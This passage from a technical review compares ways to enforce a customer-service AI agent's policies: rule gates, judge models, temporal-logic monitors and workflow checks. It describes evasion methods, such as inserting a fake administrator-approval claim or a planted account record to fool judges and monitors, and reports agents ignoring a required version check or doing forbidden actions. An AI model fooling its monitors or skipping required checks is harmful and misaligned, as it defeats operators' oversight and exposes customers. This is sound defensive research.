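Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 26B isn't much larger than GPT-OSS-20B. The safe success rates also aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues check their handwritten rules, while Sah and colleagues count any invented identifier as a violation. Some of the retail gain depends on how one interprets the confirmation rule. If a single "yes" can cover several changes, safe success in retail rises only from 47.1% to 47.8%.

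What the gates check probably matters more. The violations in Sah and colleagues' study are skipping identification, skipping confirmation and inventing identifiers. An agent can do any of these and still leave the database in the right state, so preventing them doesn't necessarily improve its score. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate prevents changes that make the task fail.

Many airline tasks also seem to need no change. When Yu and colleagues put their gate in front of Llama 3.3 70B, its success rate on airline tasks rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 conversations. Since the gate let through only 28 changes in total, at least 89 of the successful conversations changed nothing in the database. Leaving the booking alone was the right answer in these conversations, so the agent didn't need to find another way to do what the customer wanted. An airline whose customers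 mostly ask for permitted changes should expect a smaller benefit.

When the task requires more after a block, the agent needs a next step it can take. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health problems and must get a supervisor's approval before querying US Food and Drug Administration drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. In the trials with FORGE, it blocked 40 attempts and told the agents why, and they obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it.

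The opposite happened in one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, where the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five attempts. When Sah and colleagues' agents reached three rejections in a conversation, the verifier had given the same reason each time. Feedback alone is evidently not enough, but none of these studies varied the message while keeping the blocks the same, so it isn't clear how much a better message would help. For R3, the message can name the missing step, which is to ask the customer. R1 has no such step, so the most useful message may be an instruction to stop trying and tell the customer that the ticket can't be changed.

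## Rules whose terms need judgment

R5 forbids the agent from sending personal data to an unapproved address. Like R1, it is declarative and sets out no steps or order. But while the database has a field for a booking's fare, it has none for whether a message contains personal data. Suppose the agent writes to an insurer, "The passenger in 14C needed oxygen after take-off." The message contains no name, passport number or email address, but an insurer that also has the seating plan can identify the passenger.

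An engineer can't tell before the run whether a message will contain personal data, because the message doesn't exist yet. A static analyser can still confirm that R5 doesn't conflict with the other rules. During the run, the gate can check the whole message, but it still has no exact test for personal data.

Such rules are common. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and labels each with what a checker needs. For 14, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, the arguments of the proposed call are enough. Another 10 need only a record that a tool can look up. The remaining 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, for example on whether the agent asked the customer about travel insurance.

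### Replacing, approximating or reading a term

Sometimes the airline can replace a vague term with a recorded fact. For R3, its app could display the new flight and price above a "Confirm" button, and the gate could look for a record of the click. R3 would then be as easy to check as R1, but the rule would change slightly, because typing "yes" would no longer count as confirmation. Half of R5 already works this way, because an approved address is one on the airline's list. The gate can therefore allow any message to a listed address without examining its content.

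If no record exists, software may be able to approximate the term. A pattern search can find card and passport numbers in microseconds, but it would miss a phrase like "the passenger in 14C", which can also identify a person. According to Kang and colleagues, the airline policy published with an early version of FORGE relied on searches for words on hand-picked lists to interpret what people had said. A search for "yes" as a sign of consent would miss "go ahead and book it" and accept "yes, but how much is it?"

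Other terms can be judged only in context. For example, "yes" confirms a booking change only if the agent has just described that change. These judgments usually fall to a judge model, a language model that decides whether a condition holds. Kang and colleagues tested how much their judge relied on the conversation by removing the customer's and agent's messages from its input, leaving the policy and tool results. On tasks that required a change, the agent's success rate fell from 26% to zero in 104 conversations, because the judge could no longer distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones.

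### Misses and false blocks

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of violating calls that it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant calls that it blocks. Suppose the airline's agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 100 break a rule, and the judge misses 5% of violations and falsely blocks 2% of compliant calls:

| | Judge allows | Judge blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
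| Call breaks the rule | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Call complies | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |

Compliant calls far outnumber violations, so about two thirds of the blocks (198 of 293) are wrong even though both rates look low. If only 10 of the 10,000 calls broke the rule, about 95% of the blocks would be wrong.

Most judges produce a score, and the gate blocks calls that score above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations and blocks more legitimate calls. Ray, whose enforceability theorem assumed that the gate gets correct answers, also studied what happens when a judge makes mistakes. For any given information x about a call, the best possible gate compares two probabilities:

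Λ(x) = P(x | violation) / P(x | compliant)

It blocks when Λ(x) is above a threshold. Varying the threshold traces a curve of the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. Ray proves that no rule, group of judges or surrounding software can beat this curve using the same information.

For example, suppose a judge gives the same score to 10 messages that break R5 and 90 that don't. Software that receives only the score can block all 100, allow all 100 or choose among them at random, but it can't tell which 10 break R5. The theorem still allows a stronger model reading the same messages to get closer to the best curve for them. To go below that curve, the gate needs more information, such as whether the insurer has the seating plan.

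### What calibration guarantees

The airline could choose its threshold by calibration. It would collect messages known to break R5, have the judge score them, and set the threshold so that few of them get through. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control, which gives a guarantee from a finite sample without assuming any particular distribution of scores. If k of n known violations would get through, the standard formula requires

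(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ,

where δ is the highest acceptable miss rate. The extra 1 allows for the next violation, which nobody has seen yet.

The guarantee is an average over calibration samples and future violations, so it doesn't apply to any particular customer. It also doesn't limit false blocks. If no other threshold qualifies, the method blocks everything, which prevents all violations. This always happens with a 5% target and fewer than 19 known violations, because even k = 0 gives a value above 5%.

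Limiting violations across a whole conversation requires a stricter target for each call. If a conversation has ten calls and the airline accepts a 5% chance of any violation, Ray's simplest method allows 0.5% per call, which requires at least 199 known violations. Ray also gives a version that calibrates on whole conversations and avoids dividing the target. Few airlines will have 199 real messages that leaked personal data. They could write artificial ones, but the guarantee assumes that the calibration violations and future violations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

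An attacker can easily break that assumption. Ray kept the threshold fixed and inserted a 16-token claim of administrator approval into the text that the judges read. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test.

### Ray's 23 judges

Ray also had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The judges included open models, closed models and models built as guards. Ray compared them by AUC, the chance that a judge gives a random violation a higher score than a random compliant instruction. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better.

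When Ray calibrated the judges for a 5% miss rate, every one of them had to block everything because the sample was too small. Ray calibrated on half the data at a time, and with only 17 or 18 violations in each half, even a perfect judge would have had to block everything.

The results for looser targets are more informative. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, missed 1% of violations and falsely blocked 78% of the compliant instructions. The small sample matters here too, because the formula allows no misses among 17 or 18 violations, so a single low-scoring violation can lower the threshold. With a 20% target, the measured miss rate was 13.8%, but it could plausibly have been as high as 26.4%.

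These judges received short instructions without the surrounding conversation or the details of a tool call, which makes the task harder. In a separate test, Ray gave three small judges 123 pairs of cases with identical calls and instructions. The instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the untrusted version the higher score in about 97% of pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in 56%. A judge with half a billion did no better than chance. So some small models can take the source of an instruction into account, but an airline can't assume that its own judge will.

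### When a block changes what the agent does next

Ray shows why a judge's error rates on an airline's recorded conversations may not hold after the airline turns on the gate. Two agents could behave identically without a gate, and their calls could get identical scores from the judge. After a block, however, one agent stops and the other tries a different forbidden call. No amount of data from before the gate can distinguish them, but the second agent needs more blocks to keep it safe.

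Ray tested this by rerunning an agent with 7 billion parameters on AgentDojo, with 949 runs in each condition:

| | No gate | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge prevented most attacks largely by blocking most calls. The 7B judge had no statistically significant effect on attacks. In another 389 paired runs with the 7B judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 22 succeeded only with it. A gate that only blocks can't carry out an attack, so Ray concludes that the blocks changed what the agent did next. Chance could explain some of the 22 if the agent's output varies between runs.

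### Google's rules in plain English

Google offers judge models as a commercial service called semantic governance policies. The service was in preview in November 2026, as Pogorelec reported in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026). Administrators write the rules in plain English, and Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* calls them "declarative, plain-text rules". Each time the agent proposes a tool call, a language model reads the rules along with the user's request, the chat history and the list of tools. The service doesn't translate the rules into a policy language.

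The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the service replaces the call with a denial message. In an example from Pogorelec, a finance agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Like R5, this rule involves both an address that code could check and content that requires judgment.

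Several of Google's other examples don't need a judge. One forbids automated refunds above $75, and ordinary code can compare two numbers without error. Google Cloud's *Best practices* advises administrators to replace words such as "reasonable" and "expensive" with exact limits, and gives "angry shoppers" as an example of a term too subjective to work well. An administrator who follows this sensible advice will often end up with a rule that code can check without a judge.

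In a more worrying example from the same guide, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user writes that a manager has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge accepts this as documented approval. Accepting the user's word may be fine for a trusted employee, but an airline customer could just as easily claim that a supervisor had approved a refund.

Google warns that the judge's verdicts can vary and recommends starting with a dry run, in which the service logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. This is a good way to find badly worded rules, but it doesn't test how the agent will respond to a block.

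### PolicyGuard's checklists

PolicyGuard also puts a judge in front of the agent's tools, but only those that change something. Before the run, a language model turns the written policy into a checklist for each of these tools. For booking a flight, the list includes searching for flights, offering insurance and getting the customer's confirmation. When the agent proposes a call, the judge reads the checklist, the original policy and the whole conversation. It marks each item as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a message about what to do next. Under its instructions, facts confirmed by tools take priority over the customer's claims.

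Kang and colleagues tested it on the 50 airline tasks, using the same model as agent and judge. They compared it with ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a policy into Python checks that don't read the conversation. Each setup ran every task four times:

| Agent and judge | pass^4, no guard | pass^4, ToolGuard | pass^4, PolicyGuard | Seconds per conversation, no guard → PolicyGuard | Extra cost per conversation |
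|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 32 → 45 | 1.1 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 39 → 58 | 1.6 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 68 → 112 | 0.7 cents |

The gain over no guard was statistically significant when the three models were combined. It came mainly from the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse a request, which every model passed all four times. On the 26 tasks that require a change, the difference wasn't significant. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose by 4 points, compared with 12 for the separate judge.

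These results are the best argument for using judges. A judge can apply requirements about a conversation that nobody has managed to express as code, and its feedback can identify the missing step for the agent. The extra cost, about a cent per conversation, is small for an airline. The delay is harder to accept. Customers with the Gemini agent wait an extra 45 seconds on average, although part of this is the extra conversation after a block.

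The judge still allows some changes it should block and blocks some it should allow. On the tasks that called for refusal, it blocked 35 of 37 attempted changes. In one of the two it allowed, it accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, when the card's balance was too low. In the other, it accepted a flight that didn't exist on that date. The tools rejected both calls, so neither did any damage, and a simple look-up would have caught both errors.

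False blocks are harder to count. With GPT-5.4, the judge blocked 95 of 233 attempted changes on tasks that required a change, but many of those blocks may have been right because the agent had skipped a step. Some blocks were clearly wrong. For example, Gemini rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer hadn't written the single word "yes". The agent passed this task four times out of four without a guard, but only once with PolicyGuard.

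The checklist can be wrong too. Kang and colleagues compared theirs with the policy by hand and found that it fully covered 34 of the 43 requirements, partly covered 8 and left out one. It also listed one free baggage allowance as three bags instead of four. Giving the judge the original policy as well as the checklist limits the harm. When the researchers removed the policy, the judge blocked 60% of calls, up from 44%.

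### Depending on a particular model

An airline that uses a judge depends on the behaviour of one model. When Kang and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 as the agent but used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, the median check time fell from 7.9 seconds to 2.6. But pass^4 also fell, from 58% to 52%, and the agent now passed only 22 of the 24 refusal tasks consistently. A new version of the same judge model could also make the results better or worse, so the airline would need to retest and recalibrate the judge after each update. Code that compares a refund with $500 doesn't need this work, because model updates don't affect its result.

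The airline must also decide what happens when the judge is unavailable. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* sets the gateway to refuse calls if the judge fails. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents against manipulative conversations, runs PolicyGuard so that calls go through in that case. Refusing suits R5 better, because the airline can't recall a leaked email.

A judge isn't always better than compiled rules, even for policies that involve conversation. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with their own version of PolicyGuard, a slower, model-based gate, which brought no significant gain in task success. This suggests using recorded facts wherever they exist and leaving the judge only the remaining terms. For R5, the judge would assess only the contents of messages that go to unlisted addresses and in which a pattern search has found nothing.

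PolicyGuard also barely helped τ²-bench's telecom agent, whose pass^4 rose only from 19.3% to 20.2%. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, attribute this kind of failure to the judge running only when the agent proposes a change. Much of the telecom policy sets out troubleshooting steps in a fixed order, and the agent can get them wrong without proposing a change.

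## Requirements about order

The telecom troubleshooting steps are clearly a procedure, but two of the airline's rules also concern order. R2 requires identification before any account change, and R3 requires confirmation before each change. Researchers in logic and business processes can write such requirements exactly, which makes it possible to test how much a rule about order differs from a workflow.

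### R2 as a formula and an automaton

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with a few extra operators for time. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), studied the version in which every trace comes to an end, as a customer's conversation does. R2 needs only two operators:

- G p means that p is true at every step of the trace.
- O p means that p is true now or was true at an earlier step.

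With an arrow for "if … then", R2 becomes

G (change → O identify).

In words, whenever the agent changes an account, it has already identified the customer. Software can translate any formula of this kind into a finite automaton, as Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*. For R2, this gives the same two-state machine as Schneider's approach, with no move for an account change until the agent has identified the customer. Here is how it handles two traces:

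| Step | Compliant trace | State afterwards | Violating trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for flights | Not identified | Search for flights | Not identified |
| 2 | Identify the customer | Identified | Change the booking | No move, so a violation |
| 3 | Change the booking | Identified | Identify the customer | Still a violation |

R3 needs a slightly different machine because each change requires its own confirmation. Its two states are "no unused confirmation" and "unused confirmation". A "yes" from the customer moves it to "unused confirmation", and a change moves it back. Neither machine can check whether the customer confirmed the right flight, because the events are only names, without arguments. That check requires comparing the arguments of different events, which some of the agent systems below can do.

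R6 looks forward. If F p means that p is true now or at a later step, R6 becomes G (cancel → F receipt). Because the answer can change during a conversation, *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) tracks each constraint through four values, according to whether it currently holds and whether that is final:

| Latest event | R2 | R6 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation starts | Satisfied so far | Satisfied so far |
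| The agent identifies the customer | Permanently satisfied | Satisfied so far |
| The agent cancels the booking | Permanently satisfied | Violated so far |
| The agent sends the receipt | Permanently satisfied | Satisfied so far |

R6 gets a final value only when the conversation ends, which is too late for a gate.

Before the run, an engineer can also combine the automata for several constraints into one that accepts only the traces satisfying all of them. If it accepts no trace, the constraints conflict. If a step appears in none of the accepted traces, the agent can never take that step. This check would catch the pair of rules that NOMOS loaded without reporting a problem, which required each of two look-ups to wait for the other. The main difficulty is size, because combining n two-state automata can produce up to 2^n states. Ten constraints give at most 1,024 states, but a policy with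 88 could in principle give about 3 × 10^26.

### Whole processes written as constraints

In *A Declarative Approach for Flexible Business Processes Management* (2006), Pesic and van der Aalst objected that ordinary workflow models "strictly prescribe how to work" and proposed describing a process by its constraints instead. This work led to Declare, a system and family of languages in which people build a process from templates, each defined by a temporal formula.

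| Template | Meaning | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | B may happen only after A | R2: identification, then changes |
| Alternate precedence | Each B needs a new A since the last B | R3: one confirmation for each change |
| Response | Every A needs a later B | R6: a receipt after a cancellation |
| Succession | Both precedence and response | P1: an offer, then a record of the answer |

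There are also "chain" versions, which require A and B to be next to each other. The templates have a graphical form, so analysts can use them without reading the formulas, according to *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015).

*Declarative workflows* (van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg, 2009) uses Declare to describe how a hospital treats a suspected fracture. The doctor must examine the patient first. Surgery, a cast and surgical fixation each require an earlier X-ray, but a sling doesn't. Every patient gets at least one treatment, and nobody gets both a cast and fixation. Doctors can otherwise choose the order, repeat X-rays and give painkillers at any stage.

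A flowchart of the same process would be awkward because it needs a particular point at which someone chooses between a cast and fixation, and in the hospital that point isn't fixed. In Declare, a single constraint bans combining the two. The model also has an optional constraint that recommends rehabilitation after surgery and can trigger a warning to a doctor who skips it.

The two forms treat omissions differently. A workflow forbids any path that isn't in its diagram, whereas in Declare, as van der Aalst and colleagues put it, "anything is possible as long as it is not explicitly forbidden". If the airline's author forgets a case, a workflow may leave the agent stuck, while a set of constraints may let it do something harmful.

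### P1 as a set of rules

A workflow can be converted into constraints. In *Abstracting Imperative Workflow to Declarative Business Rules*, Wedemeijer (2013) transformed the main components of workflows into two declarative rules. These rules still reflect the procedure they came from, but an organisation can merge them with its other rules or remove restrictions it doesn't need.

Barbaro and colleagues proved a stronger result for workflow nets, a standard mathematical model of workflows. They convert a net into Declare constraints that allow exactly the same runs, using only three templates. The net must meet some basic conditions, for example that a run can always reach the end and that every step is possible in some run. Written with their templates, P1 becomes five constraints:

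1. The agent confirms the delay at most once.
2. Each computation needs a new confirmation of the delay since the last computation.
3. Each offer needs a new computation since the last offer.
4. Each record needs a new offer since the last record.
5. The last step is a record.

The last step must be a record. A record needs an offer, an offer needs a computation, and a computation needs a confirmation. Since the agent confirms the delay only once, each of the other steps can also happen only once. The five constraints therefore allow only one sequence, P1.

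The two versions of P1 allow the same run, so an engineer who can check one version for bad paths can also check the other, and a gate can enforce either. Contrary to the proposed mapping between form and time of checking, the choice between rule and workflow doesn't determine when to check a requirement, at least for the order of a fixed set of steps. The choice may still make the check easier or harder.

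The conversion doesn't show which parts of P1 the airline cares about. Presumably the agent could compute the compensation before confirming the delay, as long as it did both before making an offer. If each of the four steps happens once, there are 24 possible orders, and P1 allows one of them. A rule that the offer must come after the confirmation and the computation but before the record allows two. A rule that only requires the delay to be confirmed before the offer allows 12, including some in which the agent records the customer's answer before offering anything.

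Looser constraints also give less guidance. An agent can comply with every precedence constraint by doing nothing, so the airline would need to require separately that each delay complaint gets an answer. Even then, the agent would have to work out a suitable sequence itself, whereas P1 provides one.

### Which form is easier to understand and change

There is less evidence about how people work with the two forms than the long debate might suggest. *Declarative Business Process Modeling*, a review of the field, reports that Fahland and colleagues suggested each form makes a different kind of change easier. Declarative models would make it easier to change the circumstances in which something may happen, such as by adding a ban on offers to customers with an open legal claim. Workflows would make it easier to change a sequence, such as by adding a survey immediately after the agent records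 an answer.

The review also repeats the old argument that rules are easier to update when they are kept separate from procedures. An airline with 30 procedures that change accounts could update R2 once instead of 30 times. But the review warns that some declarative languages require a lot of formal logic, and it treats comprehensibility as an important concern. It cites one encouraging experiment, in which people using a planning simulator coped well with a considerable range of constraints.

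Barbaro and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that neither form is best for every comprehension task. That seems fair, and it seems a reason to value conversion between the two. None of this work tested language models as readers. The closest comparison is the telecom manual in τ²-bench, where the workflow version helped two models slightly in ordinary use.

### Agent-C: checking order as the model writes

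*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a December 2025 system that enforces constraints about order while the model is generating a tool call. Developers write the constraints in a small language with terms such as Before and After. For example, before the agent reads a retail order, it must have successfully looked up a customer, and that customer must own the order. The simple formula for R2 lacks an ownership condition, so it would let an agent identify Alice and then change Bob's booking.

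When the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and constraints into first-order logic. A solver then looks for a continuation of the trace that satisfies every constraint. If none exists, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. A cancellation without a receipt passes because the receipt could still come later, but a booking change for an unidentified customer fails.

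With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and generate from there. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this needs, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again. The small Qwen3-8B model completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C went back and 36.5% when it prompted again, which also used two thirds more output tokens.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the original τ-bench. They measured conformance, the share of runs that followed the specified policies, and counted a task as completed only if the agent also followed those policies.

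| Agent and setting | Conformance, no guard → Agent-C | Tasks completed, no guard → Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

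The Agent-C paper also introduces 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to do something forbidden, such as view someone else's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful actions in 29.4% of runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

The perfect conformance scores are weak evidence, because a system that discards every call that breaks its constraints should score 100% on them. The gains in completed tasks are better evidence, and they are large for the open model but small for the commercial ones. With Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, AgentSpec did better than Agent-C, completing 38.7%, but small differences there mean little because the original airline tasks have known faults.

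R3 exposes a bigger weakness, which is that the model could record a confirmation the customer never gave. To record confirmations, Kamath and colleagues added a tool named "action_confirmed", which only adds the customer's approval to the trace. The model calls this tool itself, so a trace with a false confirmation would still conform. NOMOS avoids this by looking for the confirmation in the customer's own messages.

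Agent-C's guarantee is also limited for rules like R6. If the agent tries to finish while a duty under an After constraint is outstanding, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. An operator then knows that a receipt is missing, but the customer still doesn't have it. The checks also take time, and Agent-C raised the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

### VIGIL: rules that several procedures share

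*VIGIL*, from June 2026, enforces the written instructions that come with agent skills, which are packages of guidance, scripts and tools. Its language can express precedence, response and absence, and it can require two events to involve the same value. In one example, an agent processing dashcam video for a self-driving car estimates how the camera moved, uses that estimate to find moving objects, and validates only the final result. This breaks the rule that the agent must validate an intermediate file before using it, and validating a different file wouldn't satisfy the rule. R3 needs the same kind of link between the flight the customer confirmed and the flight in the tool call.

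The developers tested the system on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule:

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

AgentSpec and Progent check one proposed action at a time, so they only approximated rules that depend on a longer history. The judge read the whole trace and still missed a third of the violations. This suggests that models have difficulty detecting that an earlier step is missing, although newer models may do better. On AgentDojo, where a single call often reveals the violation, VIGIL and the judge performed almost identically.

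The test set probably makes VIGIL's performance look somewhat better than it is. The developers kept a violating run only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace, which excludes violations that a monitor can't observe. In one violation that VIGIL missed, the policy required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file, but a single script did both, so the trace contained only the call to the script. Other errors came from translation. For example, a rule about bulk changes to a calendar lost the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged moving one appointment as a violation.

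VIGIL also monitored 216 runs of published skills, with outside commands replaced by harmless stand-ins. It raised 44 alerts, of which the developers confirmed 34 as violations. In a set of skills from the software company Databricks, one document requires the agent to stop if its command-line tool is older than version 0.292, but this requirement is missing from the documents with the deployment steps. An agent checked the version, didn't get a suitable answer, and ran the deployment commands anyway. This resembles the problem raised in the Manifesto, because a rule that applies to many procedures was outside the ones the agent was following.

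VIGIL uses a language model to translate each skill's instructions into formal rules, and the model may use only actions and argument names that have already appeared in the run. This keeps the rules close to what the agent does, but the rules don't exist until the run is under way, so an engineer can't check them for conflicts beforehand. Reusing translations from earlier runs would help engineers check the rules earlier. It would also save time, since translation takes about 4.1 of the 4.4 seconds that VIGIL needs for an average trace.

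### What the logs leave out

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, asked whether existing benchmarks can test rules about order. In October 2026 they replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal logic, without running any agents. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each chain harmless-looking tool calls.

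They wrote five general constraints with the same form as R2. Each requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. At least one constraint was violated in 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and in 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also in 29.3% of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs. For ordinary banking runs, the figure was 79.2%, because bank customers often ask the agent to move money.

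These numbers provide little evidence about temporal logic, because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals. Every risky action therefore lacked one, and Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts. Better logging wouldn't fix this, because an AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, and the user can't approve anything the agent proposes later. STAC allows several user messages, but only 3 of its 483 attacks had an approval before the harmful step.

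In the original τ-bench, by contrast, users send about seven messages per conversation, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations the user gave permission before the agent changed something. It would be a much better test of R3 if it had labelled attacks.

Kekatos and colleagues audited three benchmarks for missing information: AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records. None of them records real times. A rule that consent expires after 24 hours is easy to write in MonPoly's language. In logs that Kekatos and colleagues made up, the monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48. This test shows that the language can express the rule, but not how often agents would break it.

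The constraints became more precise where the logs recorded useful history. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval with a requirement that the payee had appeared earlier in the account's data. Alerts on ordinary runs fell from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79.2% to 70.0%. But the monitor accepted any text formatted like an account record, so an attacker could have avoided detection in 94% of the flagged runs by planting one such line. Counting only the results of look-ups that the agent had actually made reduced this to zero without lowering detection. An attacker who controlled the look-up tool could still avoid detection.

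Kekatos and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the information, an approval number, and the state before and after. An airline could easily record most of these in its own logs. For R3, the approval number would need to identify a specific customer message, and the customer would need a chance to answer after the agent proposes the change.

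## Workflows written as graphs or code

An engineer can check P1 for mistakes before the first customer calls if it is in a form software can read. The usual form is a workflow graph, which has an arrow from each step to every step that may follow it.

P1's four steps make a straight line, but a usable version needs branches, for example for a flight that was on time after all. Suppose an engineer's first draft looks like this:

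| Step | What may come next |
|---|---|
| Start | Confirm the delay, or go straight to computing the compensation if the customer is a gold member |
| Confirm the delay | Compute the compensation if the flight was late, or explain the refusal if it wasn't |
| Compute the compensation | Offer the compensation |
| Ask a supervisor | Offer the compensation |
| Offer the compensation | Record the answer |
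| Record the answer | End |
| Explain the refusal | Nothing |

Software finds unreachable steps by following the arrows from the start and marking every step it reaches. It never marks "Ask a supervisor", because no arrow leads there. The engineer presumably wanted the agent to ask about large amounts and forgot the arrow. Dead ends are even easier to find. "Explain the refusal" has no arrow leading out and isn't the end, so the complaint of a customer whose flight was on time would never close.

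The airline also wants every offer to come after a confirmed delay. To test this, the software deletes "Confirm the delay" and searches again from the start. It still reaches "Offer the compensation" through the gold members' shortcut, so that path offers money without confirming the delay. If the engineer sends gold members to "Confirm the delay" as well, the search gets no further than the start, which means no path can skip the step.

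The engineer can find all three faults before the run, without an agent or a customer, although the proposed mapping would leave P1 to runtime enforcement.

### When steps run in parallel

These searches assume that a case is at one step at a time, but many office procedures have several steps under way at once. Workflow nets, the models that Barbaro and colleagues converted into constraints, can represent these parallel steps with tokens that show how far a case has got. A task can run when every place leading into it holds a token. Running it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that follows it.

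Van der Aalst's *Verification of Workflow Nets* gives an early example. An insurer handles a claim for car damage by checking the customer's insurance and contacting the garage, in either order. After both tasks, it pays for the damage or sends a rejection letter. The workflow net for this process starts with one token, splits it into two for the parallel tasks, and merges them when both tasks have finished. The net has seven reachable states, so a person could check them all by hand.

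Van der Aalst calls a workflow net sound if it meets three conditions:

- Whatever has happened so far, the case can still reach the end.
- When the case reaches the end, no tokens remain anywhere else.
- Every task can run in at least one case.

Suppose the author draws a choice where the split should be, so that a clerk either checks the insurance or contacts the garage. The merge still waits for two tokens, but only one arrives, so the claim is stuck. Process designers often make mistakes like this. In *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 process models, at least 10% of which had errors. Among the software company SAP's 604 reference models, 20.9% had errors, and mismatched splits and merges caused many of them.

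Soundness is decidable for any workflow net. The proof adds a task that moves the token from the end back to the start, so that the workflow can run repeatedly. The original net is sound exactly when this looped net is live and bounded, and algorithms can test both conditions. The looped net is live if every task can always become possible again, and bounded if no place ever collects more than some fixed number of tokens. A workflow that left a token behind on each pass would not be bounded, because these tokens would accumulate.

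In *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) proved that deciding soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the net. Deciding soundness takes only polynomial time for free-choice nets, in which tasks that compete for a token all need tokens from exactly the same places. Van der Aalst expected most workflows in practice to be free-choice.

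Some ordinary features make a workflow harder to check. An airline might let customers withdraw a complaint at any moment, which cancels whatever is in progress. Van der Aalst and colleagues compared eight versions of soundness and found that all are decidable for plain workflow nets, but nearly all become undecidable once the nets can include cancellation or priorities. A checker can still determine whether many individual nets are sound, for example by listing every state if there are finitely many.

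One of the weaker versions requires only that good paths exist, and relies on a responsible user to choose them. Van der Aalst and colleagues call the stricter versions "lunacy proof" because no choice of path can get the case stuck. The stricter versions seem the right standard when a language model makes the choices.

Even the strict version can't show that the agent will take the right branch. It treats every branch as a free choice, because the real decision may depend on data or human judgment. It also uses no knowledge of the business. If the engineer repairs the dead end and the missing arrow in P1 but keeps the gold members' shortcut, the workflow is sound, yet it still offers money for delays that nobody has confirmed.

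### Agentproof

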